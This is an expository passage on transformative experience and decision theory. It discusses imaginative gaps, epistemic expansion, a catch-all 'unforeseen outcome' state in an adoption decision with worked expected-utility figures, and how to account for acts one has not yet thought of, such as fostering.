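Some gaps are easy to close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Nomy Arpaly's view that people often fail to imagine an experience because its details haven't occurred to them. For example, few people have noticed that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though anyone could work this out. A prospective parent can discover many details of parenthood by asking. Other gaps may close only when she acquires a new concept, as when Mary first sees red. Jennifer Carr calls such changes epistemic expansions and thinks we can assess them as more or less rational.

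An agent can also expect to be surprised without knowing how. Steele and Stefánsson think that standard decision theory can represent this expectation without drastic changes. She could add a catch-all state, "something happens that I haven't thought of", and estimate its average utility. In the adoption example, being a parent had a mean utility of −0.8. If she gives the catch-all a credence of 0.1 and an average utility of m, the mean becomes 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1m = 0.1m − 0.72. If acceptance is certain and not applying has a utility of 0, she should apply only if m is greater than 7.2, so the surprises would have to be very good on average. If she can say only that m is between −10 and 10, the expected utility of applying could be anywhere from −1.72 to 0.28, and she must again choose between a permissive rule and a strict one.

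She needs the catch-all less when she relies on a survey. Parents who rate their lives at 10, 3 or −12 have already lived through whatever surprised them, and their ratings include it, so a possibility can affect the average even if she never describes it. In this respect, a coarse outcome such as "being a parent" serves her better than a detailed list of everything she can foresee, which would omit what she can't foresee. The advantage disappears if her circumstances differ from those of the parents who answered, or if nobody has had the experience yet.

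People can also become aware of new acts. A woman deciding whether to adopt may never have thought of fostering, which would let her look after a child without committing permanently. Her decision table then has no row for fostering, and assigning credences to utility hypotheses won't add one. The most she can do in advance is add the act of waiting a month and talking to more people, and estimate its value from how often this has led her to a better option before.
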